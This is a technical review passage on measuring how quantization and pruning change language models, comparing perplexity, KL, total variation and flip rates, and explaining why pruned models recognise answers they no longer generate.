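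| Method | Type | WikiText perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning, 50% | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning, 4 of every 8 weights | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

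Perplexity ranks the six methods in the right order for classification. For numerical questions, it ranks GPTQ too high. GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but loses more points than AWQ and RTN. The original model answered 43.9% of FinQA's multi-step calculation questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for the AWQ model and 36.9% for the GPTQ model.

The perplexity ranking misplaced one method out of six, and that method did only 0.4 points more damage than RTN. Perplexity did identify the pruned models as the worst, but it could not show which abilities were damaged. The Wanda model kept about 71% of the original's classification score but only 35% of its score on numerical questions, and its FinQA accuracy fell to 6.7%.

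Some of this gap may come from free generation rather than arithmetic. Ye and colleagues scored classification by comparing the probabilities of given labels, while the numerical questions required the model to write out an answer. GPTQ's perplexity may also be misleadingly low, because the method adjusts weights to fit calibration text from the same collection as the perplexity test.

### What perplexity is still good for

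Perplexity takes one pass over a text and requires no labelled answers, so it is practical to compute for every version of a model. It also rises steeply when a model collapses. Plain SVD, for example, raised it to 20,061. *CoCurve* (2026), which compares pruning methods, shades perplexities so high that small differences between methods no longer matter in practice.

It would probably have caught the N:M failures too. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) repeated two of the LLM-KICK tasks with newer Qwen3 models. They compared N:M pruning by weight size with their own method, in which a language model decides which layers to prune and by how much. In all the pruned versions, between 42% and 46% of the weights were zero.

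| Version | Qwen3-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B factual accuracy | Qwen3-4B perplexity | Qwen3-4B factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.72 | 50.56% | 13.64 | 32.43% |
| Layers chosen by a language model | 19.06 | 25.16% | 39.40 | 2.08% |
| Four zeros in every eight weights | 60.67 | 1.33% | 81.28 | 0.51% |
| Two zeros in every four weights | 103.01 | 0.22% | 319.75 | 0.20% |

Kodathala and Vunnam introduce their work by claiming that N:M pruning destroys factual recall while barely raising perplexity, but their own measurements show large increases. For both models, ranking the versions by perplexity also gives the same order as ranking them by factual accuracy. The size of the increase is harder to interpret. In the 8B model, perplexity doubled and factual accuracy halved, whereas in the 4B model, perplexity nearly tripled and factual accuracy fell by 94%.

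Perplexity often ranks compressed models correctly within one family of methods. *Revisiting Offline Compression* (2023) tested compressed versions of BERT, an older language model, on two tasks, and the version with the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning usually performed best afterwards. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, found that the relationship depends heavily on the test. Among low-rank versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3, the strength of the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Xu attributes the difference to scoring, since HellaSwag scores the probability of a whole ending, which is close to what perplexity measures, while BoolQ scores a single token. This is plausible, but BoolQ was the only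 one of the six tests with single-token scoring.

A large increase in perplexity on text like the model's intended input is a good reason to reject a compressed model. If the increase is small, the model still needs testing, because low-rank models that pass a perplexity limit can still write false or unwanted content.

Perplexity is more informative when it is measured on the compressed model's own answers. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. They removed a quarter or half of the experts, by deleting them or merging them into others, and tested the models on real tasks from a web-hosting company. With a quarter removed, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its quality on writing tasks after deletion but only 62.5% after merging, even though the two methods scored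 within a point of each other on standard benchmarks. The original model's perplexity on the compressed models' answers did track quality on these tasks. Those answers contain the compressed model's mistakes, unlike a Wikipedia article.

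## How far have the next-token probabilities moved, and how many choices does that change?

Perplexity uses only the probability of the actual next token at each position. To compare two models directly, the evaluator runs the original and the compressed model over the same text with teacher forcing and compares the probabilities they give to every token in the vocabulary at each position. This requires no reference answers, because the original model is the standard.

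### Distances between two distributions

Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the original model gives to token v at position t, and qₜ(v) the compressed model's probability for the same token. Over a text of T positions, the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

At each position, KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the original model's token probabilities to the compressed model's, weighted by the original's probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. KL is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. It has no upper limit, because a token that is likely under the original can add an arbitrarily large amount if its probability under the compressed model is close enough to zero.

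Total variation (TV) has a simpler formula:

TV = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ | pₜ(v) − qₜ(v) |

It always lies between 0 and 1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the share of probability that would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each model with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

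M is never close to zero where either model's probability is high, so JS has an upper limit (0.69 nats, or 1 bit). The last measure, the token flip rate, is the share of positions at which the two models have different most probable tokens, regardless of how much the probabilities changed.

The four-token example from the perplexity discussion, where both models had the same perplexity, shows how these measures differ. The real token's probability comes first in each pair.

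| Positions | Original | Compressed | KL | JS | TV | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.311 | 0.063 | 0.30 | No |
| 2 and 4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Average | | | 0.196 | 0.042 | 0.25 | 50% |

The first KL value, for instance, is 0.6·log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.1) = 0.311. All three distances are larger at positions 1 and 3, where the compressed model has only become more confident in the same choice. The distances include every change in probability, even when the most likely token stays the same.

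KL also depends on which model's probabilities are used to weight the average. Swapping the two models in the example lowers it from 0.196 to 0.154. Most of the studies below weight by the original model, but *RAZOR* (2026), a paper on deleting experts from mixture-of-experts models, weights by the compressed model, which gives the reverse KL. With half the experts removed, its method had a lower reverse KL than an earlier method, REAP, in 73 of 80 comparisons, but a perplexity closer to the original's in only 47. Reverse KL was therefore a poor guide to which method's perplexity was closer to the original's.

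Khanal and Capone found a similar disagreement between metrics when they pruned LLaMA-2-7B by increasing amounts. As sparsity increased, JS divergence rose steadily and GPT-4's ratings of the answers fell, but perplexity under SparseGPT and Wanda barely changed until half the weights had been removed.

### Answers that change while the score stays level

Many evaluations record only whether each answer is right. For these, an evaluator can compute the answer flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. This takes as little computation as accuracy, but the evaluator must keep the original model's result for every question.

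You can't infer much about the answer flip rate from the two models' accuracies. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) work out the limits in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. If both models score 60%, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The answer flip rate is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice that share, so it can range from 0% to 80%.

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues applied six kinds of quantization to five chat models and tested them on seven tasks, mostly multiple-choice. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. That maximum came from an 8-bit version of Llama2-7B on MMLU, which lost 2.4 points of accuracy. A 4-bit version of the same model lost only 0.6 points, but 8.3% of its answers flipped. One 8-bit method flipped about 1% of answers or fewer in most cases.

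These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues exclude them because two models rarely produce the same wrong text when they write freely. Counting them on multiple-choice tasks would raise the rates by 20–40%.

Pruning had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of Llama2-13B, its MMLU accuracy at first stayed level, but flips rose almost linearly. With Wanda, flips also rose steadily as sparsity increased, while accuracy barely changed. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, caused many flips even when it removed very little. Dutta and colleagues tested pruning on fewer models and tasks than quantization.

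About as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Random damage ought to lower the score, because a right answer can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can change to only one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama2-70B has an average margin of 0.76 when it is right and 0.43 when it is wrong. Answers with small margins change more easily, and a disproportionate share of them are wrong.

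The original model answers about 63 of every 100 questions correctly. Quantizing it to 4 bits changes 5.0% of those correct answers, which lowers the score by 3.2 points. It also changes 13.2% of the 37 wrong answers, or 4.9 questions, and half of these become right, which adds back 2.4 points. Random changes would be right only a third of the time, but the right option is often already the model's second choice. Overall, the score falls by only 0.8 points, although 8 answers in 100 are different.

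Flips were more common on harder tasks and in smaller models, which fits the margin explanation. They were also common when the model had to write out a calculation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 4-bit version of Llama2-70B scored 2.1 points lower than the original, and 18.5% of its answers flipped. On TriviaQA, a set of easier trivia questions, 4.3% flipped.

Dutta and colleagues also found that ranking compressed models by KL gives nearly the same order as ranking them by answer flips, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. They therefore recommended reporting both. But you can't use a rank correlation to estimate how many flips to expect at a given KL, such as 0.04.

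### Total variation comes close to counting token flips

Felicio studied that question for token flips in October 2026. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies were altered in nine ways: pruning by weight size, Wanda, SparseGPT, layer removal, four forms of quantization, and adding random noise to the weights. About a quarter of the copies are pruned. None were made by low-rank factorisation or channel deletion, so the results may not apply to those methods.

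For each of 54 pairs of model and text type, Felicio took either greedy continuations from the original model or real Wikipedia text, and scored every altered copy on the same sequences. The token flip rate was close to the total variation throughout, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.10 thus means that roughly one greedy choice in ten has changed.

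The flip rate and the average total variation need not be close. The ratio of the first to the second is 2 in the four-token example, and it would be zero for a model that only became more confident. The ratio is 1 in an idealised case where only two tokens compete at each position and gaps of every size between their logits are equally common. Plotted against the gap, the probability of one token is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If compression shifts the gap by an amount d, the curve slides sideways by d. Total variation at a position is the vertical distance between the old and new curves, so its average is proportional to the area between them. That area is d, because the curves are d apart horizontally at every height from 0 to 1. The choice changes wherever the shift moves the gap across zero, which happens over a range of gaps that is also d wide, so the flip rate equals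 the average total variation.

Real models differ from this case because small gaps are more common than large ones, which adds flips, and because tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel. Adding random noise of the right size to the original model's logits predicted the measured ratios with a median error of about 3%. The ratio therefore seems to depend mainly on the original model and the text, as long as compression disturbs the logits roughly at random.

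Speculative decoding offers a practical test of how well total variation and KL predict agreement between two models. A small draft model proposes tokens, and under greedy decoding the full model accepts those that match its own most probable token. Felicio tested two Qwen3 models with smaller or quantized drafts. Total variation, measured beforehand with teacher forcing, predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1–2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and 18–22% on code.

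### Why token flips follow the square root of KL

If compression shifts the gap between the top two logits by a small amount d, the model's top choice can change only where the original gap was smaller than d. If gaps near zero are evenly spread, the number of such positions grows in proportion to d, and so does the number of changed choices.

When d is small, KL grows in proportion to d². KL is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so its lowest point is at d = 0, and a smooth curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point. If flips grow in proportion to d, then they grow in proportion to the square root of KL.

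For a two-token distribution of 0.6 and 0.4, reducing the logit gap by 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.024 and a KL of 0.0012. Reducing it by 0.2 doubles the total variation to 0.049 but quadruples the KL to 0.0049.

Felicio fitted flips to a power of KL and found average exponents from 0.48 on real Wikipedia text to 0.53 on GSM8K, close to the 0.50 of an exact square root. The square-root rule works up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Above that, it increasingly underestimates the number of flips.

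Lowering KL therefore reduces the number of changed tokens by a smaller proportion. A method with a quarter of another's KL still changes about half as many tokens. For example, Google trained some versions of Gemma-3 to tolerate 4-bit weights. These versions had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary 4-bit quantization, but 55% to 77% as many changed tokens.

### Averaging makes KL depend on the text

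Papers report KL averaged over positions, but we expect flips to scale with the average of its square root, which can differ between texts with the same average KL. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every position has a KL of 0.01, so the square root averages 0.1. In the second, four positions have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the square root averages only 0.02. We should therefore expect about five times as many flips in the first text.

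Mathematics resembles the second text because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Felicio measures this concentration with a factor that equals 1 when every position has the same KL and falls as the divergence becomes more concentrated. The factor was 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.75 on Wikipedia text, and it explained 70% of the variation in how KL converts to flips. Across all pairs of model and text, a KL of 0.04 nats would correspond to from 2.6% to 11.3% of tokens changed.

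Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at each position, so averaging across positions doesn't distort it. JS still has the problem because it grows like KL close to zero. The number of flips per unit of the square root of JS varied 3.6-fold across models and texts, compared with 4.0-fold for KL and 1.33-fold for total variation.

This matters when someone compares numbers from different papers. Felicio took all pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the model with the higher flip rate had the smaller distance.

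| What the two models have in common | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is adequate for ranking methods within one experiment. Even across experiments, it ranks nine in ten pairs correctly, but a reader can't tell which pairs it ranks incorrectly.

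Differences in units and estimation methods can also make KL figures misleading. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives reference points for judging whether a KL is large. Across 50 popular models, the median KL was 0.44 bits per byte of text for 8-bit quantization and 0.49 for 4-bit. Fine-tuning moved models by 0.40, two models of the same type were typically 0.95 apart, and two random models were 2.2 apart.

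These values can't be compared with Felicio's. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte would be roughly 1.2 nats per token, while the median for her 8-bit models was 0.0009. The models and methods differ, but a gap of more than a thousandfold probably comes mostly from how Kishino and colleagues estimate KL. They infer it from how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies across 10,000 whole passages, rather than comparing distributions token by token. Their values are useful for comparison with one another, but they include no pruned models.

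Anyone who can run both models on the relevant text can count flips directly instead of converting from KL, since both measurements take the same single pass. The main pitfall is rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, the top two tokens had exactly equal logits at a median of 1.2% of positions, and at up to 6.2% for some models and texts. When the changes are very small, these ties account for most of the flips. Felicio therefore recomputed the output head in 32-bit precision for the analyses that depend on margins.

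### What a small distance guarantees

Flips and total variation have been nearly equal in real models, but this isn't guaranteed. If the most probable token changes at a position, however, total variation there is always at least half the difference between the original model's probabilities for its top two tokens.

To see why, suppose the original gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4. For B to become at least as likely as A, A's loss and B's gain must add up to at least 0.2. Total variation equals the total probability lost by tokens that fall, and also the total gained by tokens that rise, so neither A's loss nor B's gain can exceed it. Total variation must therefore be at least 0.1. The converse is false, since total variation is 0.3 at positions 1 and 3 of the four-token example and the choice stays the same.

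The limit also applies to averages. For any threshold h,

flip rate ≤ (share of positions with a margin below h) + 2·TV/h

For example, if 5% of positions have a margin below 0.2 and average total variation is 0.01, at most 15% of choices can have changed. The usual ratio would give about 1%. In Felicio's data, the limit held at all 2.76 million changed positions, but the measured flip rates were typically 16% of the maximum it allows. The limit is more useful for single positions, where it can prove that a confident choice has not changed.

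KL has a similar guarantee. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on attention, shows that the first choice can't change if KL at that position is below m²/2, where m is the margin. For a margin of 0.2, the threshold is 0.02 nats.

### Code, new models and layer removal

Felicio set some criteria before collecting the data for two further tests. In one, eight of the original 19 models wrote Python code, a kind of text the main study had not included. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight.

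KL was a much worse predictor of flips. Felicio had predicted that, for each model, every method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve relating KL to flips, but this failed for all eight models. Pruning was among the main exceptions. Compared with the curve fitted to the other methods, SparseGPT models typically changed 21% more tokens and Wanda models 12% more. Pruning spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens, so KL understated how many of them changed.

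The other test used three new models, real quantization software and four types of text. At least one model failed each of the four criteria that involved total variation. The median ratio had to stay between 0.99 and 1.25 for every model and text, but on code it was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite. At least 90% of the altered copies had to have ratios between 0.89 and 1.29, but only 75% of Mistral-Nemo's did on Wikipedia text and 58% on code. Every copy quantized with real software had to fall in that same range, but one of the 38 had a ratio of 0.85 (Mistral-Nemo on code). Granite's miss is trivial, but Mistral-Nemo's are more serious because a ratio carried over from one text to another also predicted its flips with a median error of 15.6%, above the permitted 10%. The same prediction from KL was off by 51.8%.

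Layer removal is the least certain case. In the main study, it was the only method that clearly departed from the common KL curve, with 5.5% fewer flips than expected. The deviation is small, but the estimate is based on only 24 copies.

Khan and Tiwari (2026) found in *Sirius-Tiamat* that total variation no longer tracked changed decisions when they deleted a model's layers. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options without writing any text. When they rounded its weights, the median ratio of changed decisions to total variation was 0.92, close to Felicio's. When they deleted six layers, much of the probability moved without changing the first choice. Only 0.9% of decisions changed on material like the training data, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 5.9% to 39.2%.

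The test material also made a large difference. On questions from public benchmarks, deleting the same six layers changed 9.1% of decisions, ten times as many. The ratio on those questions was 1.75 across all methods, although Khan and Tiwari had predicted less than 0.6. They warn that the model performed near chance on these questions, where small margins are expected. Laya is a small model of another design, so these results don't refute Felicio's. But for a model with whole layers removed, counting the flips is safer than inferring them.

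### From changed tokens to changed answers

Total variation predicts token flips at the positions where it was measured, but it predicts answer flips much less well. Qamar and colleagues compared two 4-bit formats on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge. One of them, a mixed format, keeps the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

| Model | 4-bit format | Accuracy change, points | Answer flips | Total variation |
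|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | Mixed | +0.3 | 3.43% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B | Uniform | −0.2 | 4.84% | 0.560 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mixed | −0.2 | 2.72% | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Uniform | −0.1 | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixed | −1.2 | 3.26% | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | Uniform | −1.9 | 4.08% | 0.030 |

Within each model, the format with the higher total variation also flipped more answers. This relationship does not hold across models. The uniform versions of LLaMA and Mistral flipped the same share of answers, though total variation was seven times higher in LLaMA. Mistral had the lowest total variation but lost the most accuracy.

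The two columns measure different things. Qamar and colleagues computed total variation over the whole vocabulary at the position just after the prompt, but scored answers by comparing the probabilities of two complete options. Probability can move between tokens that begin neither option, and they prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase the distance.

Counting answer flips can also miss changes. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B answered "True" to every question at every level of quantization. Their accuracy stayed at 62.2% and no answers flipped, even where the distributions had changed. A flip rate of zero is evidence that a compressed model is faithful to the original only if the original's answers vary.

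### Distance has no direction

A compressed model's score depends on how many answers changed and on how many of the changes were improvements. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write this as

new score = old score + (changed answers / all questions) · (2f − 1)

where f is the share of changes that are improvements. If 20 of 100 answers change and only a quarter of the changes are improvements, the score falls by 10 points.

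One study tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, mathematics and other tasks. Across all versions, higher KL correlated with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among versions close to the original, which are the ones people usually choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. In that group, KL still correlated with the number of changed answers (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but it hardly predicted whether the changes were improvements. Replacing KL with the share of unchanged first-choice tokens gave the same result.

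Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the close group partly by looking for where the correlation vanished, so its absence there is less surprising. They got similar results when they instead chose versions with at least 99% of the original's score, but scores that close together leave little real difference for any measure to predict. The finding is a good reason not to choose between two nearly faithful models by a small difference in KL, but it is no reason to stop using KL to reject badly damaged ones, where the correlation was strong.

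At larger distances too, models equally far from the original can differ in accuracy. Felicio's two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B both had a KL of 0.10 nats, but one scored 33.3 points worse than the original on GSM8K and the other 4.8 points better. This may be because the changes fell on different tokens. Replacing "so" with "thus" in a worked solution counts as one flip, just as replacing a 7 with an 8 does, but the changed digit is more likely to make the answer wrong.

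## Why can a pruned model recognise an answer that it no longer writes?

Most papers on pruning report multiple-choice scores, and in most multiple-choice tests the model writes nothing. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. A model "recognises" an answer in this limited sense if it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. To write the answer, it has to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, usually many times in a row.

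He and colleagues measured both abilities in Mistral-7B-Instruct after deleting eight attention sub-layers or eight feed-forward sub-layers.

| Test | Original | Without 8 attention sub-layers | Without 8 feed-forward sub-layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Generation, average of five tasks | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
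| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Without the attention sub-layers, the model kept its full multiple-choice score but lost two fifths of its generation score. Without the feed-forward sub-layers, it wrote almost no correct answers. The averages slightly exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of task, because guessing scores about 40% on these multiple-choice tests and nothing on the generation tasks. Counting only the points above guessing, the model without feed-forward sub-layers lost 17% of its multiple-choice score and 96% of its generation score.

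The gap also appears when a pruner deletes parts of layers. Zhang and colleagues removed 21% of Qwen3-8B's parameters by narrowing its layers and deleting three of them. Its average on four multiple-choice tests fell from 79 to 69, but its average on eight generation tasks fell from 75 to 16. (Their generation scale starts at about 5, because a judge gives even useless text 1 point out of 10 on half of the tasks.)

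These comparisons use different questions for the two formats, so the generation tasks might be harder. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by using MMLU for both. It deletes layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then either scores the options by probability or lets the model write until it reaches an answer. Deleting middle or deep layers made the written answers substantially worse, but scoring by probability showed much less damage.

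### From similar logits to a different choice

To explain the gap, He and colleagues measured how pruning changes the values a model computes. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a text, replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version, and compared that layer's output with the original's. They compared the hidden states, and the logits and probabilities computed from them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Except at the first and last layers, the hidden states and logits stayed very similar, while the probabilities often changed a lot. They conclude that the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, amplifies small deviations.

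They support this with two approximations for small changes. If pruning changes the logits z by Δz, then

1 − cos(z, z + Δz) ≈ ‖Δz⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²)

1 − cos(p, q) ≈ Varᵣ(Δz) / (2T²)

Here Δz⊥ is the part of the change perpendicular to z, p and q are the probabilities before and after pruning, and T is the temperature. The variance in the second line weights each token by the square of its probability, so only the most likely tokens matter. Unlike the second line, the first divides by the squared length of the whole logit vector, which makes the result tiny when the vector is long.

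A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see the effect.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | |
| Logits, pruned | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2 | 0.9992 |
| Probabilities, original | 0.622 | 0.377 | 0.0002 | |
| Probabilities, pruned | 0.425 | 0.574 | 0.0002 | 0.926 |

The logit vectors point in almost the same direction, but the first choice has changed from A to B. Cosine similarity shows a much larger change after the softmax than before it.

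A greedy model makes the wrong choice here because two logits were close and pruning reversed their order. The softmax did not cause the switch, since token B already had the higher logit and the softmax never changes the order of the tokens, though it does matter for sampling.

Whether the softmax amplifies a change also depends on how the change is measured. Nair proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) that at a temperature of 1, the distance between two sets of probabilities is at most half the distance between their logits. This holds for straight-line distance and a family of similar measures. In the example, the logits move by 0.57 and the probabilities by 0.28. At temperature T, the maximum ratio between the two distances is 1/(2T), so the softmax can increase the distance only when T is below 0.5.

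Both descriptions are correct, because cosine similarity responds to the size of a change relative to the vector's length. The logits move by 4% of their vector's length and the probabilities by 38% of theirs, even though the absolute change in the probabilities is half that in the logits. The starting length of the logit vector is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding 100 to every logit in the example would raise the cosine similarity above 0.99999 without changing any probability. High similarity between logits is therefore poor evidence that two models will make the same predictions.

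Similarly, a layer can barely change the hidden state and still matter a lot for accuracy. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from three models and compared the loss of accuracy with how much each layer changes the hidden state's direction, which is the quantity Block Influence uses. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). OLMo's layer 16 barely changes the direction, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, apparently because later layers build on its small contribution. Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that a transformer with perfect accuracy can lose all of it when the layer that changes the direction least is deleted, however small that change is.

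This limits what He and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements can show, because they compare outputs at the swapped layer, before later layers have acted on the difference. He and colleagues are right that nearly parallel logits can produce different text, and their formulas predict the size of the changes well, but the evidence that the softmax is the root cause is much weaker.

### Why a short list is easier than a long answer

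A multiple-choice test compares only the listed options, so a rise in any other token's probability does not affect the result. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options 0.05 each. If pruning lowers the right answer to 0.15 and raises some unlisted word to 0.3, the right answer still scores highest among the options, but greedy decoding writes the unlisted word.

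In Qwen with eight attention sub-layers removed, He and colleagues found something close to this. On multiple-choice prompts, the option letters were usually not among the most probable tokens. Pruning changed the top of the distribution considerably but often left the letters ranked in the same order. In such cases, the test compares the probabilities of tokens that neither the original nor the pruned model was likely to write.

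Answering a multiple-choice question also takes one decision, whereas writing a solution takes many. If each of 100 tokens had a 1% chance of ruining the solution, 37% of solutions would succeed. He et al. found that the original and pruned models were most similar at the first generated token, when both had the same prompt, and that their probabilities diverged sharply afterwards. Some of this divergence isn't damage, though, because by then the two models may be continuing different texts.

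Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, used SparseGPT to prune a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out long working before its final answer, and tested it on competition mathematics. With teacher forcing on the original's working, the model with 60% of its weights at zero still recognised where to stop. It gave the marker that ends the working a probability of at least 0.92 at the original's stopping point.

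In free generation, the pruned model often failed to stop. On problems the original had solved, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% at 50% sparsity to 16.8% at 60%, while the share with a wrong final answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. On the same test, 41.4% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, but the model kept writing, often in a repetitive loop. Pruning at 70% also damaged recognition, and the probability of the stopping marker fell to about 0.04.

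### The same question asked in two ways

Compression may erase an answer from a model or only make it harder to reach. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) calls these possibilities "forgotten" and "displaced" knowledge. Restoring forgotten knowledge would require training, while a suitable prompt could bring back displaced knowledge.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions before and after pruning. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a multilingual set, and asked Qwen3-8B each one in two ways. In open generation, the model wrote a short answer using greedy decoding. In multiple-choice scoring, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and three wrong ones. They kept only the questions that the original model answered correctly both ways, set half of its weights to zero with Wanda,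 and asked those questions again.

Many answers became recognition-only: the pruned model still chose the right option on the multiple-choice test but no longer wrote the answer itself. This happened to 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Few answers were lost in both formats. If pruning had erased the answers, the model would have guessed only a quarter of them correctly on the multiple-choice test.

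Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and on another dataset, with recognition-only rates of 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The pattern also held when the wrong options were harder to rule out. Calibrating Wanda on all nine languages instead of English alone improved both kinds of score but did not change the gap between them.

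In recognition-only cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model's probabilities. The right answer has been demoted, meaning it stays near the top but is no longer the first choice. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. That is a more useful comparison than the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. These ranks cover only the first token, though, and many different answers can begin with the same one.

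Sampling provides better evidence because it tests whole answers. Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each model, using 100 questions per language, and counted a question as recovered if any of the ten answers was right.

| | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered greedy accuracy by 9.1 points, but it lowered recovery, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in ten samples, by only 0.7 points. Ten samples recovered about 31% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong with greedy decoding, compared with about 20% for the original model. The recovery rate is an upper limit on what a user could gain, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer.

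Each TyDiQA prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, so the model has to find the answer in the text rather than recall it from its weights. Jaiswal and colleagues had already found that pruning damages recall sooner than the use of supplied text. The demotion of answers in TyDiQA is therefore weak evidence about what happens to facts the model must recall.

The scoring is also strict about wording, counting an answer as right only if it contains the reference answer. In Wen and colleagues' example, the question is when the Azores were discovered. The original model writes "Around 1427" and the pruned model writes "the 15th century", which they count as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century. The pruned model has become vaguer rather than mistaken. That is still drift, but it makes the recognition-only rates hard to interpret as error rates.

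Adding one solved example to the prompt closed much of the gap between the original and pruned models in most languages.

| Language | Gap without an example, points | Gap with one example, points |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |

An example can show the model what form an answer should take, but it cannot supply the answer to a different question. The model could therefore still produce most of these answers, and part of the original gap probably came from answering in the wrong form. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, likewise found that the ability to follow instructions collapses first under structured pruning, well before knowledge or reasoning. They think much of the measured loss is a general failure to respond coherently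 to the prompt.

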